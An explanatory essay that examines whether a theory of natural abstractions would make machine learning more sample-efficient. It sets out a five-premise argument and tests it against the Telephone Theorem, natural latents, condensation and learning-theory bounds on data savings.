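# Would a theory of natural abstractions make machine learning more sample-efficient?

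## The argument and the ideas it uses

The natural abstraction hypothesis is the conjecture that very different learners (people, animals, artificial neural networks) end up with roughly the same high-level concepts if they live in the same world, because some ways of summarising that world are far more useful than others. John Wentworth, an independent researcher in AI alignment (the effort to make AI systems do what people want), has developed the idea mainly as a route to safer AI, but the work might also make AI more capable as a side effect. If researchers knew exactly which concepts learners converge on, engineers could perhaps build that knowledge into machine learning systems, which would then learn from less data.

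### The apple puzzle

The argument that a theory of natural abstractions would make machine learning more sample-efficient starts with how babies learn words. In *Natural Abstractions with John Wentworth*, a May 2022 interview with AXRP podcast host Daniel Filan, Wentworth pointed out that a baby who sees an apple and hears the word "apple" once or twice has more or less learned the word. This looks impossible given how many things the word could mean.

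An image of one million pixels, each black or white, holds a million bits, so there are 2^1,000,000 such images. (Wentworth spoke of a megabyte, but his numbers fit a megabit, the size *Towards a Less Bullshit Model of Semantics* (Wentworth and Lorell, 2024) uses when it restates the puzzle.) A classifier is a rule that labels each image "apple" or "not apple", so there are 2^(2^1,000,000) classifiers. If a learner starts with all of these as equal candidates, each labelled image rules out half of those that remain, and it needs 2^1,000,000 labels to reach a single classifier. That number has 301,030 digits, compared with about 80 for the number of atoms in the observable universe.

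A small example shows the problem. Four black-or-white pixels can form 16 images, and there are 65,536 classifiers that sort those images into two classes. Suppose a learner has seen labels for 15 of the images. Two classifiers still fit all the labels, and they differ only on the last image. If every classifier is a candidate, the learner cannot generalise from the 15 labels to the sixteenth and has to be given the label for every image.

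Yet children do generalise. Kemp, Perfors and Tenenbaum (2007) note that children can learn some words from one labelled example, even though many other meanings that no child seems to consider are logically possible. Xu and Tenenbaum (2007) argue in *Word Learning as Bayesian Inference* that learners combine the examples with prior knowledge of which meanings are plausible. Wentworth similarly concluded that a baby must already have some notion of what sort of thing a word can attach to, and he proposed natural abstractions as the source of that notion.

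His explanation is that the world offers a limited stock of useful summaries. A baby who has looked at and handled enough fruit has grouped apples together before anyone names them, and the adult who says "apple" has formed the same group, so the baby only has to learn which group the word refers to. In a simple model by Wentworth and Lorell, two agents sort unlabelled data into clusters before attaching words to them. About one labelled example per cluster is enough, provided the clusters overlap little. One example can suffice because the object belongs to only one cluster, so calling it an apple rules out every other cluster as the word's meaning. With a million clusters, that narrows the possibilities as much as halving them twenty times.

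The explanation also requires gaps between the concepts. If there were a continuous range of apple-like concepts, one example would not be enough to tell which of them the adult meant. In the discussion below his post *Testing the natural abstraction hypothesis*, Wentworth (2021) argued that the space of natural abstractions is approximately discrete. A mind may or may not use the concept of a tree, but no other natural concept is arbitrarily close to it.

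Filan connected the puzzle to statistical learning theory, the mathematics of when a rule that fits past examples will also fit new ones. If a learner can arrive at only a few rules, and the true rule is one of them, then a rule that fits the training examples is unlikely to be far wrong on new ones. Natural abstractions might be that short list. If so, researchers could find out which abstractions are natural, build a system that considers only those, and expect it to learn from closer to the number of examples a baby needs.

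The puzzle is weaker evidence than its large numbers suggest, because the baby's one or two examples are labels that come after a great deal of unlabelled experience. Vong and colleagues (2024) trained a model on recordings from a camera worn by one child between the ages of 6 and 25 months. The 61 hours of video, with 600,000 frames and 37,500 transcribed utterances, covered about 1% of the child's waking hours, which would total some 6,000 hours. Steven Byrnes, another alignment researcher, drew the same distinction between experience and labels in the comments on Wentworth and Lorell's post. He said that a brain first uses sensory input to build a model of the world that includes a teddy-bear concept, and later ties the words "teddy bear" to that concept. Byrnes considers the first stage the hard part. Wentworth agreed that there are two stages. So 2^1,000,000 is the number of labels a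 wholly unprepared learner would need, not an estimate of the data a theory would save.

The other reason is that the baby's expectations may reflect the peculiarities of human brains rather than the structure of the world. A commenter on the same post observed that millions of years of evolution have already equipped a newborn's brain to detect features and separate objects from their background. The puzzle proves that babies have strong expectations, but a theory of the world's structure would recover those expectations only if they reflect that structure.

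### The terms

An abstraction is a summary of a system that drops most of the detail and keeps what is needed for some range of predictions. Wentworth's example in the interview was the water bottle beside him. It contains more than 10^23 particles, but someone who wants to pick it up needs only six numbers for its position and orientation, and a few more for the lid.

A natural abstraction is one that many kinds of learners in the same environment would come to use. *Natural Abstractions* (Chan, Lang and Jenner, 2023), a review and critique of Wentworth's programme, gives the example of a mouse running from a cat. The mouse needs to know the cat's position and direction. It doesn't need to know how each hair moves, because noise makes the effects of those movements unpredictable by the time they could reach the mouse. A dog chasing the cat, or a robot vacuum cleaner steering around it, would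 need the same summary.

The natural abstraction hypothesis, as Wentworth put it in 2021, has three parts. For most systems, the information that matters far from the system fits in a summary much smaller than the system itself. These summaries are the concepts people ordinarily use. A wide variety of learners will arrive at approximately the same ones. The hypothesis allows a mind to lack some natural abstractions. Chan, Lang and Jenner give the example of a person who has never seen snow and so has no concept of it, but who will learn the concept from very few examples once snow falls.

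Sample efficiency is how little data a learner needs to reach a given level of performance. Bennett (2024) explains it with two students: if one grasps a concept after four worked examples and the other after five, the first is more sample-efficient. Compute efficiency is how little calculation a learner needs to reach a given level of performance. If both students learn the method from the same four examples, but one works it out over lunch and the other takes a week, they are equally sample-efficient and the quicker one is more compute-efficient. A learner can have all the data it needs and still have a lot of calculation to do, just as the pieces in a jigsaw box fully determine the picture, so that more pieces would not help, but still have to be put together.

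A learner's hypothesis class is the set of rules or models it can arrive at. A detective with a closed list of six suspects has a small one. The short list makes the case quicker to solve, but if it omits the culprit, the detective will never solve it. Restricting a machine learning system's hypothesis class carries the same risk, because if the class excludes the right answer, no amount of data will let the system learn it.

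Inductive bias is whatever makes a learner prefer some hypotheses over others that fit the data equally well. For example, most people who see 2, 4, 6 expect 8 next, though endlessly many rules produce those three numbers followed by a different one. *Model-agnostic Measure of Generalization Difficulty*, a talk from the Center for Brains, Minds and Machines at MIT, describes a successful hypothesis as one that fits both the training data and the learner's biases. When the amount of data is fixed, the biases must rule out any wrong hypotheses that the data don't.

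The distinction between class and bias matters for the recipe. Wentworth and Lorell infer from the apple puzzle that the set of possible word meanings must be small. A commenter disagreed, giving an example in which Bob is somewhere in the galaxy and can send Alice only a few words. He says "the moon", and Alice, who also comes from Earth, knows which moon he means and that it has only one habitable base. Bob could have described any place in the galaxy, so the set of possible messages is huge, but Alice understands him because they share expectations. On this view, only the set of meanings with a significant prior probability has to be small.

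Neural networks look more like Bob and Alice than like the detective. Filan mentioned in the interview that a network can memorise images made of random pixels with random labels, though this takes somewhat longer than learning from real photographs. Its hypothesis class therefore includes nonsense, but it is biased towards more orderly hypotheses. For such systems, the recipe would mostly mean changing this bias, since they don't work from a short list of permitted concepts.

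### Why alignment researchers want the theory

Wentworth wanted a theory of abstraction for reasons other than building a better learner. In *The Plan* (2021), his account of his research priorities, he lists the questions he considers stuck without one. The first is whether a trained AI has internal notions of "tree" or "car", and how closely they match the human ones. The second is how to translate an AI's concepts into human terms reliably enough to miss nothing important. The third is how to write down formally what people value, since they care about trees and cars rather than quantum fields.

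Researchers who study these questions hope to read the concepts inside an AI, so that its developers can check which ones it is using, and to make the right concepts its goal. Shallow Review's *Natural abstractions*, an entry in a survey of AI safety research, describes a plan to find the component inside an AI that functions as its goal and replace it with the user's values, expressed in abstractions the AI already has. The survey estimates that the field has between one and ten full-time researchers.

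Both hopes depend on knowing what kind of mathematical object a concept is. A researcher needs to know this to find "tree" among the numbers in a neural network, and an engineer who wants a network to form that concept sooner would like to know it too. The worry about capabilities comes from this overlap. A theory that helped the researcher would probably interest the engineer, though it is less clear whether the engineer could do much with it.

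### Five premises

Spelled out, the argument that a theory of natural abstractions would make machine learning more efficient has five premises.

1. Many learners converge on the same abstractions.
2. A theory can specify what these abstractions are, or what form they take, precisely enough to guide the design of a learner.
3. A learner designed in this way needs less data.
4. It can find the abstractions at a practical computing cost.
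5. Developers would not get the same gain anyway.

The argument needs all five.

Premise 1 is most or all of the natural abstraction hypothesis. Chan, Lang and Jenner found in 2023 that no theorem yet implied it. *Abstractions are not Natural*, a critical essay from 2024, argues that we should expect systems to converge on the same abstractions only if they face similar environments, selection pressures and constraints, and that a system able to model every detail of the world could do without abstractions. This is a serious objection to using the hypothesis to predict how an arbitrary future mind will think. It matters less here, because developers train their systems on human text and photographs, for human purposes and with finite computing power.

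Premise 2 has an "or" in it because a theory could supply either a list of concepts, such as "apple" and "tree", or only the general form that any such concept must have. Wentworth expects the form, in which case a learner built on the theory would still have to see apples to learn that concept. In the interview he distinguished mathematical abstractions such as information, for which the theory might be nearly enough, from physical ones such as "water bottle", which may still need a lot of data about our particular world.

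Byrnes doubts that even the form is available for many concepts. He suspects that they can be characterised only as whatever a human brain's learning algorithm produces. For example, "behind" implies a person looking at a scene from somewhere, and "butterfingers" makes sense only to a listener who can follow the analogy. Wentworth concedes part of this, chiefly for analogies and words loaded with human values, but he thinks words like "behind" might depend on having vision and not on having a human brain. The more of these cases Byrnes is right about, the smaller the share of learning that a theory could help with.

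Premise 3 is about data and premise 4 is about computing, and they need separate evidence because of the jigsaw problem. Researchers can use mathematical bounds on a learner's error to work out how much data a smaller set of candidates saves, but those bounds don't cover how long the search takes. One reviewer of Chan, Lang and Jenner's article complained that work on natural abstractions had engaged too little with learning theory about which abstractions a learner can acquire with a feasible amount of data and which it can acquire with a feasible amount of computing.

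Premise 5 is in tension with premise 1. If all sorts of learners converge on the natural abstractions, then the neural networks that developers already train presumably do too. Filan suggested that neural networks generalise at all because they tend to learn the natural abstractions, although they could represent almost anything. If so, they already have at least part of the bias that the recipe would install. A narrower version of the argument can still work, but it requires that existing systems reach the natural abstractions late or wastefully, and that knowledge of the theory gets them there sooner than the improvements developers would make without it.

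### Description, test and procedure

"A theory of natural abstractions" could mean a description of what natural abstractions are, a test for whether a given candidate is one, or a procedure for finding them with a practical amount of resources. For example, gold can be described as the element with 79 protons, and an assayer can test whether a given lump is gold. A mining company needs a procedure for finding where to dig, which neither the description nor the test provides.

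Existing work on abstraction is strongest at describing abstractions. Wentworth and Lorell's *Natural Latents* (2025) defines a candidate for the natural abstraction by two mathematical conditions, which can also serve as a test. In their earlier clustering model, they used an off-the-shelf algorithm to find the clusters in a small set of flower measurements, and used the theory only afterward, to calculate how nearly the result met the conditions. Wentworth made the same distinction in his reply to Byrnes, where he wrote that understanding what the relevant concepts are does not necessarily make it possible to learn them efficiently.

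He has wanted a procedure from the start. The goal of his 2021 project was an "abstraction thermometer", an algorithm that would take an environment and return its abstractions in a standard format. Computing them by brute force was intractable even for reasonably complex simulations, so the first task was to look for practical shortcuts. One commenter on the project post thought that an algorithm which provably learned all learnable abstractions would be, "if practical", very close to superintelligent AI, since much of science consists of learning the right abstractions from data. An impractical algorithm, such as one that took longer than the age of the universe to run, would settle some philosophical questions but would not speed up learning.

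A description alone is not enough to take the argument past premise 2, because designers might know what a good concept looks like and still not know how to make a network form one. A test helps more, but if it is used only as a filter, it accepts or rejects candidates that come from somewhere else. With 2^(2^1,000,000) candidates, as in the apple example, such a filter is of little use unless something guides the order in which they arrive.

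Machine learning systems improve by adjusting themselves step by step to lower the loss, a score of how badly they are doing. If a test can measure how far a candidate falls short, and not merely whether it fails, designers can add the shortfall to the loss, and training will push the system towards concepts that pass. The commenter who thought a practical procedure would come close to superintelligent AI made a similar proposal in the same comment. Wentworth's central condition is that the parts of a system are independent of one another given the summary, and the commenter suggested adding this condition to the loss as another term, alongside established penalties for complexity. This would make the test part of a procedure without a separate breakthrough in search. It would still be unclear whether the extra term takes little compute to calculate, and whether a system trained with it learns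 any faster than one trained without it.

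## What the theory of natural abstractions says so far

The argument's first two premises are that many learners converge on the same abstractions and that a theory can specify these abstractions precisely enough to guide the design of a learner. Several theorems bear on these premises. The theorems concern which information lasts as it spreads through a system and when one agent's concepts can be translated into another's.

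### The Telephone Theorem

In the game of telephone, players whisper a message along a line, and most of it is usually lost by the end. Wentworth's Telephone Theorem is about the part that survives. Suppose the message is the suit of a playing card. Every player passes on the colour correctly, but has a 10% chance of switching to the other suit of that colour. The suit carries two bits of information, one for the colour and one for which of that colour's two suits it is. About 1.53 bits remain after one pass, and 1.01 after ten. In the long run only the colour survives, because it is the only part that every player copies without error.

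The theorem covers any chain in which each link depends only on the one before. Information about the start can't grow from link to link or fall below zero, so it must level off. From then on, neighbouring links hold almost the same information about the start. Wentworth and Lorell write in the 2025 update to *The Plan* that information which travels a long way in time or space must be approximately conserved.

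Their standard example, and the most convincing case for premise 1, is an ideal gas in a box. Each collision between molecules multiplies any uncertainty about their velocities, so an observer who doesn't know the starting state perfectly soon loses track of them. The total energy, the number of molecules and the volume of the box stay the same, and after a short time only these help to predict the gas. A human, an alien and a superintelligence would all have to rely on the same three numbers, because the chaos is a property of the gas.

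Apples and trees are harder to summarize than gases, and the theorem doesn't guarantee the small summary that the example suggests. If every player copied the suit perfectly, the theorem would still hold, but the summary would be as large as the original message. Wentworth had once written that the existence of summaries much smaller than the system was "basically proven". Chan, Lang and Jenner pointed out in 2023 that his theorems put no limit on the size of the summary, and he conceded that he had been overexcited.

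They also objected that the theorem describes what survives at infinite distance, whereas most useful abstractions matter only at finite distances. For example, a gear's speed matters to someone standing a few feet away, but noise washes it out before it reaches another galaxy. A theory that kept only what survives at infinite distance would discard most of the concepts a learner needs.

### Natural latents

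Wentworth agreed with the objection about infinite distance, and his later work with Lorell applies to finite systems. *Natural Latents* starts with two observable parts of a system, X1 and X2, and a latent variable Λ (lambda), which is a quantity in a model that nobody observes directly but that explains what they do observe. Λ is a natural latent if it meets two conditions:

- **Mediation:** X1 and X2 are independent of each other given Λ, so P(X1, X2 | Λ) = P(X1 | Λ) × P(X2 | Λ).
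- **Redundancy:** either part is enough to work out Λ, so Λ = f1(X1) = f2(X2) for some functions f1 and f2.

In the gas, X1 and X2 could be two well-separated chunks, and Λ the temperature. We can determine the temperature from either chunk. Once we know it, examining the molecules in one chunk doesn't help us predict those in the other. Mediation ensures that Λ includes all the information the parts share, and redundancy excludes information found in only one of them.

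Real systems meet these conditions only roughly, so Wentworth and Lorell measure the shortfall in bits. With two parts, X1 and X2, the mediation error is the information X1 still gives about X2 after we know Λ. The redundancy error is H(Λ | X1) or H(Λ | X2), the uncertainty about Λ that remains after we see only one part.

Some systems have no natural latent. Suppose two weather forecasters each predict rain on half of all days, and agree on 90% of days. If Λ is the first forecaster's prediction, mediation holds exactly, but the second forecast leaves 0.47 bits of uncertainty about Λ. If Λ is a constant, there is no uncertainty about it, but it explains none of the 0.53 bits of information that the forecasts share. No choice of Λ brings both errors close to zero. An exact natural latent exists only when the parts are independent given some quantity that each part determines exactly.

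### When one agent's concepts contain another's

The central theorem concerns two agents, Alice and Bob, who make the same predictions about X1 and X2 but may explain them with different latent variables. If Alice's latent is natural, and Bob's accounts for all the dependence between X1 and X2, then Alice's latent is a function of Bob's, meaning it can be computed from his.

The proof is short in the exact case. Once we fix the value of Bob's latent, X1 and X2 vary independently. Alice's latent can still be determined from either X1 or X2 alone, and the two values must always match. Two independent quantities can always match only if both are constant, so fixing Bob's latent also fixes Alice's.

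The converse also holds, so only natural latents come with this guarantee. Bob could use X1 itself as his latent, because X1 and X2 are independent given X1. For the guarantee to hold, Alice's latent must then be a function of X1, and by the same reasoning a function of X2, which is the redundancy condition. If Alice and Bob both use natural latents, each latent is a function of the other, so the two agents have the same concept under different labels.

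If Bob uses X1, he satisfies the theorem even though he has memorised half of the raw data and formed no abstraction in the ordinary sense. The theorem guarantees that the information is present, but not that Bob has isolated it or could extract it with reasonable effort. Wentworth and Lorell expect systems with limited bandwidth to isolate natural latents, because these are the smallest variables that mediate between the parts. They offer this as an intuition, and the evidence that real networks converge comes from experiments, so the theorem supports premise 1 only conditionally.

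### A coin flipped 2,000 times

*Natural Latents* gives the example of Carol, who has a coin of unknown bias (its long-run share of heads) and considers every bias from 0 to 1 equally likely. She flips it 1,000 times to get a first batch, X1, and another 1,000 times to get a second, X2. The bias mediates between the batches exactly, because if Carol knows that it is 0.6, the first batch doesn't help her predict the second. The bias is also approximately redundant, because either batch gives a good estimate of it. A coin with a bias of 0.6, for example, will usually land heads between 570 and 630 times per batch. So the bias is approximately a natural latent over the batches.

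The calculation uses the median of a batch, which shows whether heads or tails came up more often, because no finite batch reveals the bias exactly and the median is a coarser quantity. Without any data, Carol has one bit of uncertainty about the median of the first batch. Seeing the second batch cuts this to 0.058 bits on average, and nearly all of the remaining uncertainty comes from coins that are close to fair. By the approximate version of the theorem, the bias determines the median to within the mediation error plus twice the redundancy error, which is 0 + 2 × 0.058, or about 0.12 bits. A direct calculation puts the actual uncertainty at about 0.04 bits, so the bound is loose but still informative.

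The median is not a natural latent, because it does well on redundancy but badly on mediation. If Carol knows only that heads came up more often, the coin might land heads 51% of the time or 99%, and the first batch would help her predict the second by showing which. The exact bias has the opposite weakness. Rounding the bias to the nearest tenth would be a compromise, with some error in both redundancy and mediation.

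How Carol groups the flips also matters. If each of the 2,000 flips counts as a separate part, the bias is far from redundant, because a single flip gives little information about it. Wentworth and Lorell recommend grouping observations into large chunks, which usually gives much tighter bounds.

### What the agents must already share

The theorem applies only once Alice and Bob assign the same probability to every combination of X1 and X2, which means they have finished learning about those parts of the world. It holds even if Alice needed a hundred examples to get there and Bob needed a million. It also doesn't address whether Bob would have needed fewer examples if he had known to look for a natural latent. That is premise 3, and it needs a different kind of mathematics.

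The agents must also agree on how to divide the system into parts. Chan, Lang and Jenner showed why this is a strong requirement with an example of two particles on a line that are always on the same side of zero. Either particle's position determines the side, so the side is redundant information. But a physicist could equally describe the pair by its centre of mass and the distance between the particles. In that description only the centre of mass determines the side, so the side is no longer redundant, even though the particles haven't changed.

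Wentworth replied that physics supplies a preferred division, because causes act locally. A learner's senses don't normally mix together five distant patches of the world, and the information shared between patches doesn't depend on how the learner describes each patch internally. His critics were not convinced, because it is also reasonable physics to describe a large group of particles by their centre of mass and their distances from it. The 2025 theorem doesn't settle this dispute, because it assumes that the agents have already agreed on a division. For photographs or video, the local division is probably good enough. The right parts are much less obvious for a learner of law or grammar.

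Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute published a harsher review in 2023, though he shares Wentworth's hope of explaining "tree" and "window" roughly as physics explains energy. He judged Wentworth's technical results suggestive at best and thought Wentworth had oversold them. The theorem he examined most closely required infinitely many variables, and he couldn't derive a version that worked for finite systems. He objected to Wentworth that there are only finitely many windows. Wentworth accepted that he had underestimated how hard the finite case would be, but doubted that this explained all of their disagreement.

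They also discussed a generalised form of the Koopman–Pitman–Darmois theorem, which shows that if a small summary of a system exists, most of the system's probabilities take a mathematically convenient form. Soares objected that the summary's existence was what needed explaining, and Wentworth agreed that this was a large gap. Wentworth also told Chan, Lang and Jenner that his proof connecting the theorem to redundant information was wrong, and that he thought the claim itself was 80% likely to be false.

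*Natural Latents* answers part of this criticism, since it deals with finite systems and has explicit error bounds. But its examples are still coins, dice and gases. Soares wanted to know why good summaries exist for things like windows. The paper provides a way to recognise such a summary but doesn't explain why one should exist.

### What is missing

In the 2025 update, Wentworth and Lorell describe natural latents as arguably the only rigorous foothold on the problem so far, and they are now looking for the next one. One gap is that the theory identifies which information has to pass between the parts of a system, but not the form it should take. A network could store the same temperature as a single number or spread it over a thousand numbers. This matters for premise 2 because an engineer designing a network has to choose a form.

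Wentworth and Lorell note that technical diagrams, from electronic circuits to dependency graphs, nearly all consist of boxes joined by lines, and they ask whether all high-level descriptions naturally take this form. A commenter suggested, more mundanely, that we draw diagrams this way because people can't follow many interacting causes at once. Nobody draws a diagram of why methanol freezes at −98°C and not −96°C, because it would have too many arrows for anyone to understand. If the commenter is right, the format reflects human limitations and would be a poor guide to building a machine that doesn't share them.

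The theory also doesn't supply the laws that relate the variables it identifies. It might identify pressure, volume and temperature as the variables worth tracking in a gas, but a learner given those variables would still need data to learn the equation that relates them.

The theory also lacks an efficient way to fill in low-level detail. Suppose a system has to generate a small patch of bark, given that the picture contains a tree. The patch must fit its surroundings, so the system first needs plausible surroundings, and Wentworth and Lorell don't know how to sample those.

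The theory also needs a way to separate one concept from another. Chan, Lang and Jenner noted in 2023 that its mathematics defined all of a system's redundant information at once, without dividing it into concepts such as "apple" and "tree". Wentworth and Lorell have since made some progress by looking for components that are natural over different chunks of a system. This approach can pick out the separate wires and transistors in a circuit.

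### Condensation

Sam Eisenstat's theory of condensation, published in 2025, deals with many concepts at once. *Condensation* (Demski, 2025) explains it using the example of an information desk. Visitors arrive with one or more questions, and the clerk fetches every notebook tagged with any of them. The aim is to organise the notebooks so that the clerk fetches as little text as possible. If answers about fluids and animal populations both use differential equations, that material should go in a shared notebook tagged with both subjects. Otherwise the clerk has to fetch it twice for a visitor who asks about both.

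*Elementary condensation* (Kirchner, 2026) gives an example small enough to calculate. A fair coin selects a topic, animals or tools, and each of three words is then chosen from two on that topic, such as "cat" and "dog". Each word carries two bits, one for the topic and one for the choice within it. If we file each word separately, we read four bits to answer a question about the first two words, because we read the topic twice. If we file the topic once, under all three words, we read three bits, which is the minimum.

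Eisenstat proved that any two filing systems that come close to the minimum for every question contain roughly the same information under roughly the same tags. This result resembles the natural latent theorem, but it covers many concepts at once, some broad and some local. Like that theorem, it takes the variables as given. It also doesn't account for how hard the notebooks are to use, since the clerk in Demski's story can follow any instructions without effort.

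The theory still has trouble with simple cases. *A way to think about Condensation in the algorithmic setting* considers a version that works with strings of data instead of probabilities. For a random string in which 70% of the digits are 1, one note would ideally record the 70%, and a separate note for each digit would hold the remaining information, about 0.88 bits. But a written note can't be shorter than one bit, so the separate notes add up to far more than the best compression of the string. The system then has to either leave out the 70% or group the digits together. Eisenstat may have a fix, in which the shared note generates probabilities for the others.

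The main open problem in *Research directions in condensation* (Eisenstat, 2026) is to find conditions loose enough for interesting data to meet but strict enough that good descriptions still agree. The worked example involves sums of dice rolls, and Eisenstat would like less artificial ones. A picture of a tree has trouble meeting the strictest conditions, because they require the tree's shape to be recoverable even when any one branch is left out. A path that moves up or down at random raises a different problem. One person might summarise it by its position at certain times, and another by its position at other times. Each position in one summary follows fairly reliably from a few in the other, but the positions don't match one to one. The two descriptions can then both be good and agree about the path as a whole without sharing a list of concepts, which is weaker than the agreement premise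 1 requires.

### Concepts that change with capacity

Both theorems assume that an agent can store everything the parts have in common. *Natural Abstraction*, an essay on which information agents with different goals would choose to keep, studies agents that can't. An agent sees a situation, compresses it into one of a limited number of signals, and acts on the signal alone. The essay shows that the best way to compress situations into three signals can have nothing in common with the best way to compress them into four.

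A card game shows how this can happen. The deck has twelve cards, one for each combination of three colours and four shapes. One player sees a card and sends a signal to a partner, who can score either 10 points for correctly naming its colour or 11 for correctly naming its shape.

With three possible signals, the best plan is to signal the colour, which scores 10 every time. Signalling the shape would leave one shape without a signal and score 8.25 on average. With four signals, the best plan is to signal the shape, which scores 11 every time. A card's colour is unrelated to its shape, so players with the extra signal replace the old concept with a new one rather than refining it.

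The payoffs in such examples are contrived, and the essay describes other settings in which agents do converge. The examples prove only that convergence can fail when learners differ in capacity. They are still a reason for caution about building the concepts of a small learner, such as a baby, into a much larger one. The essay also finds that if we assume nothing about the environment or the agents' goals, all agents agree that one summary is at least as good as another only when the first contains all the information in the second. Any stronger convergence has to come from structure in the world or similarities between the agents.

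### Description, test or procedure

The theory now specifies what a natural abstraction would be, but only given a division of the world into parts and the probabilities relating them. As Wentworth expected, it describes the form of a concept but doesn't list concepts.

The theory also supplies a test, since anyone who knows the probabilities can calculate the errors in mediation and redundancy, or a condensation score. Kirchner calculated the condensation score for features extracted from small language models. Some came from a sparse autoencoder, which finds features that are rarely active, and others from principal component analysis, which finds the directions in which the data vary most. On artificial data with seven planted concepts, the autoencoder's features got 86% of the way to the best possible score, and the principal components fell well short. The autoencoder's features also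 scored better on the openings of children's stories, by a smaller margin, but worse on a task in which the model had to remember which of 50 words had come first.

These results suggest that the score measures something real, because the method whose assumptions suited the data scored better. Kirchner didn't check whether two representations with good scores contain the same concepts, which is what matters for premise 1. Kirchner also didn't try training a network to improve its score, which would be a step towards turning the test into a procedure.

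There is no general procedure yet for computing natural abstractions. Wentworth reported in 2022 that attempts to compute them in the Game of Life, a simple simulated world on a grid, had basically failed, although a narrower attempt on an image-generating network had gone well. Kirchner notes that Eisenstat's paper has forty pages of mathematics but no algorithm. Even scoring a candidate becomes difficult as the data grow, because the number of possible tags roughly doubles with each additional word, from seven for three words to more than 10^15 for fifty. For now, an engineer who wanted to use the theory would have to get candidate concepts from an existing learning method and use the mathematics to judge them.

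## How much data a known abstraction would save

Researchers can't yet produce a list of natural abstractions, but learning theory lets us estimate how much data one would save. A system given exactly the right concepts could need far fewer labelled examples, in some simple cases a hundred times fewer. This is good support for premise 3. However, a system can get most of that saving by learning the concepts itself, from unlabelled data or from other tasks. The theory would then make that earlier learning more efficient, which is a different saving and harder to estimate.

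### A shorter list of candidates

Consider a learner with a finite hypothesis class H. The class contains |H| rules, one of which is correct. The learner sees m random labelled examples and picks any rule that fits them all. A standard result in statistical learning theory guarantees that this works if

m ≥ (ln|H| + ln(1/δ)) / ε

Here ε (epsilon) is the highest error rate we will accept on new examples, δ (delta) is the highest chance we will accept of getting a rule with a higher error rate, and ln is the natural logarithm. Setting ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05 means we want at least a 95% chance of getting a rule that is right on at least 90% of new examples.

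With a class of 2^1000 rules, ln|H| is about 693.1 and ln(1/δ) is about 3.0, so about 6,961 examples are enough. With a class of 1,000 rules, ln|H| is only 6.9, and about 99 examples are enough.

The bound holds because a rule that is wrong on more than 10% of images has less than a 90% chance of correctly labeling a randomly chosen image. Its chance of getting 99 in a row right is less than 1 in 33,000. Even if 999 of the 1,000 rules are that bad, the chance that any of them gets all 99 right is at most about 3%.

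Daniel Filan suggested in the AXRP interview that natural abstractions act as a smaller hypothesis class of this kind. If 1,000 natural abstractions could replace the 2^1000 rules, the learner would need about a seventieth as many labeled examples. The theory wouldn't have to be very precise. If it left a million candidates, 168 examples would be enough, only 69 more than for a thousand.

The number of examples needed depends on the logarithm of the number of candidates, so an exponentially smaller search space does not mean exponentially fewer examples. This also limits the benefit Wentworth described in the interview, where he said a good formulation of abstraction would "massively exponentially narrow down the space" to search when learning human values.

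A baby needs far fewer than 99 examples because the bound covers the worst-case set of rules. It allows for rules that disagree on only a tenth of images, and these take many more examples to tell apart than the barely overlapping clusters in Wentworth and Lorell's model.

The guarantee also assumes that the correct rule is in the class. According to *Theoretical Models of Learning to Learn* (Baxter, 2020), if the class contains a perfect rule, the error with m training examples falls roughly as 1/m, so halving it takes twice as many examples. Without a perfect rule, the gap between performance on the training examples and on new ones falls only as 1/√m, so halving it takes four times as many. More data can't make up for the missing rule, so a theory that left out concepts a task needs could permanently limit the learner's accuracy.

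Neural networks can memorise random labels, so their hypothesis class is enormous, and a different version of the bound is more relevant to them. It replaces ln|H| with ln(1/p), where p is the prior probability that the learner gives to the correct rule. If p is one in 1,000, about 99 examples are enough for a 10% error rate, however many other rules the learner could arrive at. Each doubling of p saves about seven examples at that error rate.

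In this version, the saving depends on the initial value of p. A theory that raised p from one in 2^1000 to one in 1,000 would save more than 6,800 examples. But if ordinary training already gives the correct rule a probability of one in a million, the same theory would save only 69. The seventyfold saving comes from a comparison with a learner that has no useful preferences, which developers don't use in practice.

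### Features that many tasks share

Concepts are useful partly because they help with many tasks, whereas the learner so far has had only one rule to learn. *A Model of Inductive Bias Learning* (Baxter, 2011) gives the example of reading handwriting. A processing step that corrects for small shifts and rotations helps with every character, so a system that has learned it from some characters can use it for the rest. In one experiment, Baxter and Peter Bartlett trained a measure of similarity on 400 Japanese characters and then used it, unchanged, to learn 2,600 others.

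In Baxter's model, the number of examples a learner needs for each task scales as a + b/n. Here n is the number of tasks, a is the number of examples each task would need if the learner already had the right features, and b measures how many different sets of features it has to consider. If a is 10 and b is 10,000, then ignoring constant factors, a learner with one task needs about 10,010 examples. With 100 tasks it needs 110 for each, and with 10,000 tasks it needs 11. A learner given the features from the start needs 10 per task, however many tasks there are.

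Knowing the features therefore saves about 10,000 examples in total, whether there is one task or 10,000. Baxter also proved that, for features that are either on or off, no learner can avoid a data requirement of this form. The extra information a Bayesian learner needs to predict the labels grows in proportion to a + b/n when it doesn't know the features, and in proportion to a when it does. The advantage of knowing the features is therefore not a product of loose bounds.

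In this model, the features are guaranteed to work on new tasks only if the learner has seen enough different tasks, and Baxter's bound on that number grows with b. *On the Theory of Transfer Learning* (Tripuraneni, Jordan and Jin, 2020) gives a better guarantee by assuming more about how the tasks are related. The total data needed to learn the shared features from t tasks grows as C(features) + t × C(task), where C measures the complexity of the set of options the learner chooses from. After that, the data needed for a new task grows only with C(task).

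This result has three main conditions. The learner must be able to represent the true features and the true rule for each task, all the tasks must have the same distribution of inputs, and the training tasks must be diverse enough. For example, if colour matters for a new task but did not affect any earlier one, the learner could not have learned which of its candidate features tracked colour correctly.

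Du, Hu and colleagues (2020), in *Few-Shot Learning via Learning the Representation, Provably*, studied a case simple enough to quantify. Suppose each input consists of 1,000 raw measurements, but every task depends on them only through the same 10 features, each a weighted sum of the measurements. The answer to each task is a weighted sum of the 10 features, plus noise.

A learner using only data from the new task has to estimate 1,000 weights, and its error after n examples is about 1,000/n. If it already knows the 10 features, the error is about 10/n. If it learns the features from N examples of other tasks, the error is about (1,000 × 10)/N + 10/n. The table compares the three cases for a target error of 0.1, measuring error relative to the noise and omitting constants and logarithms.

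| Where the 10 features come from | Examples of the new task | Examples of other tasks |
|---|---|---|
| The learner doesn't use them | 10,000 | None |
| It learns them from 50 other tasks | 111 | 1,000,000 |
| It knows them in advance | 100 | None |

Using shared features cuts the data for the new task about a hundredfold, but a learner can get nearly all of that saving without a theory, by learning the features from a million examples from other tasks. Knowing the features in advance saves those million examples and a further 11 on each new task. The million works out to 100 examples per task if developers reuse the features for 10,000 new tasks, or one per task if they reuse them for a million.

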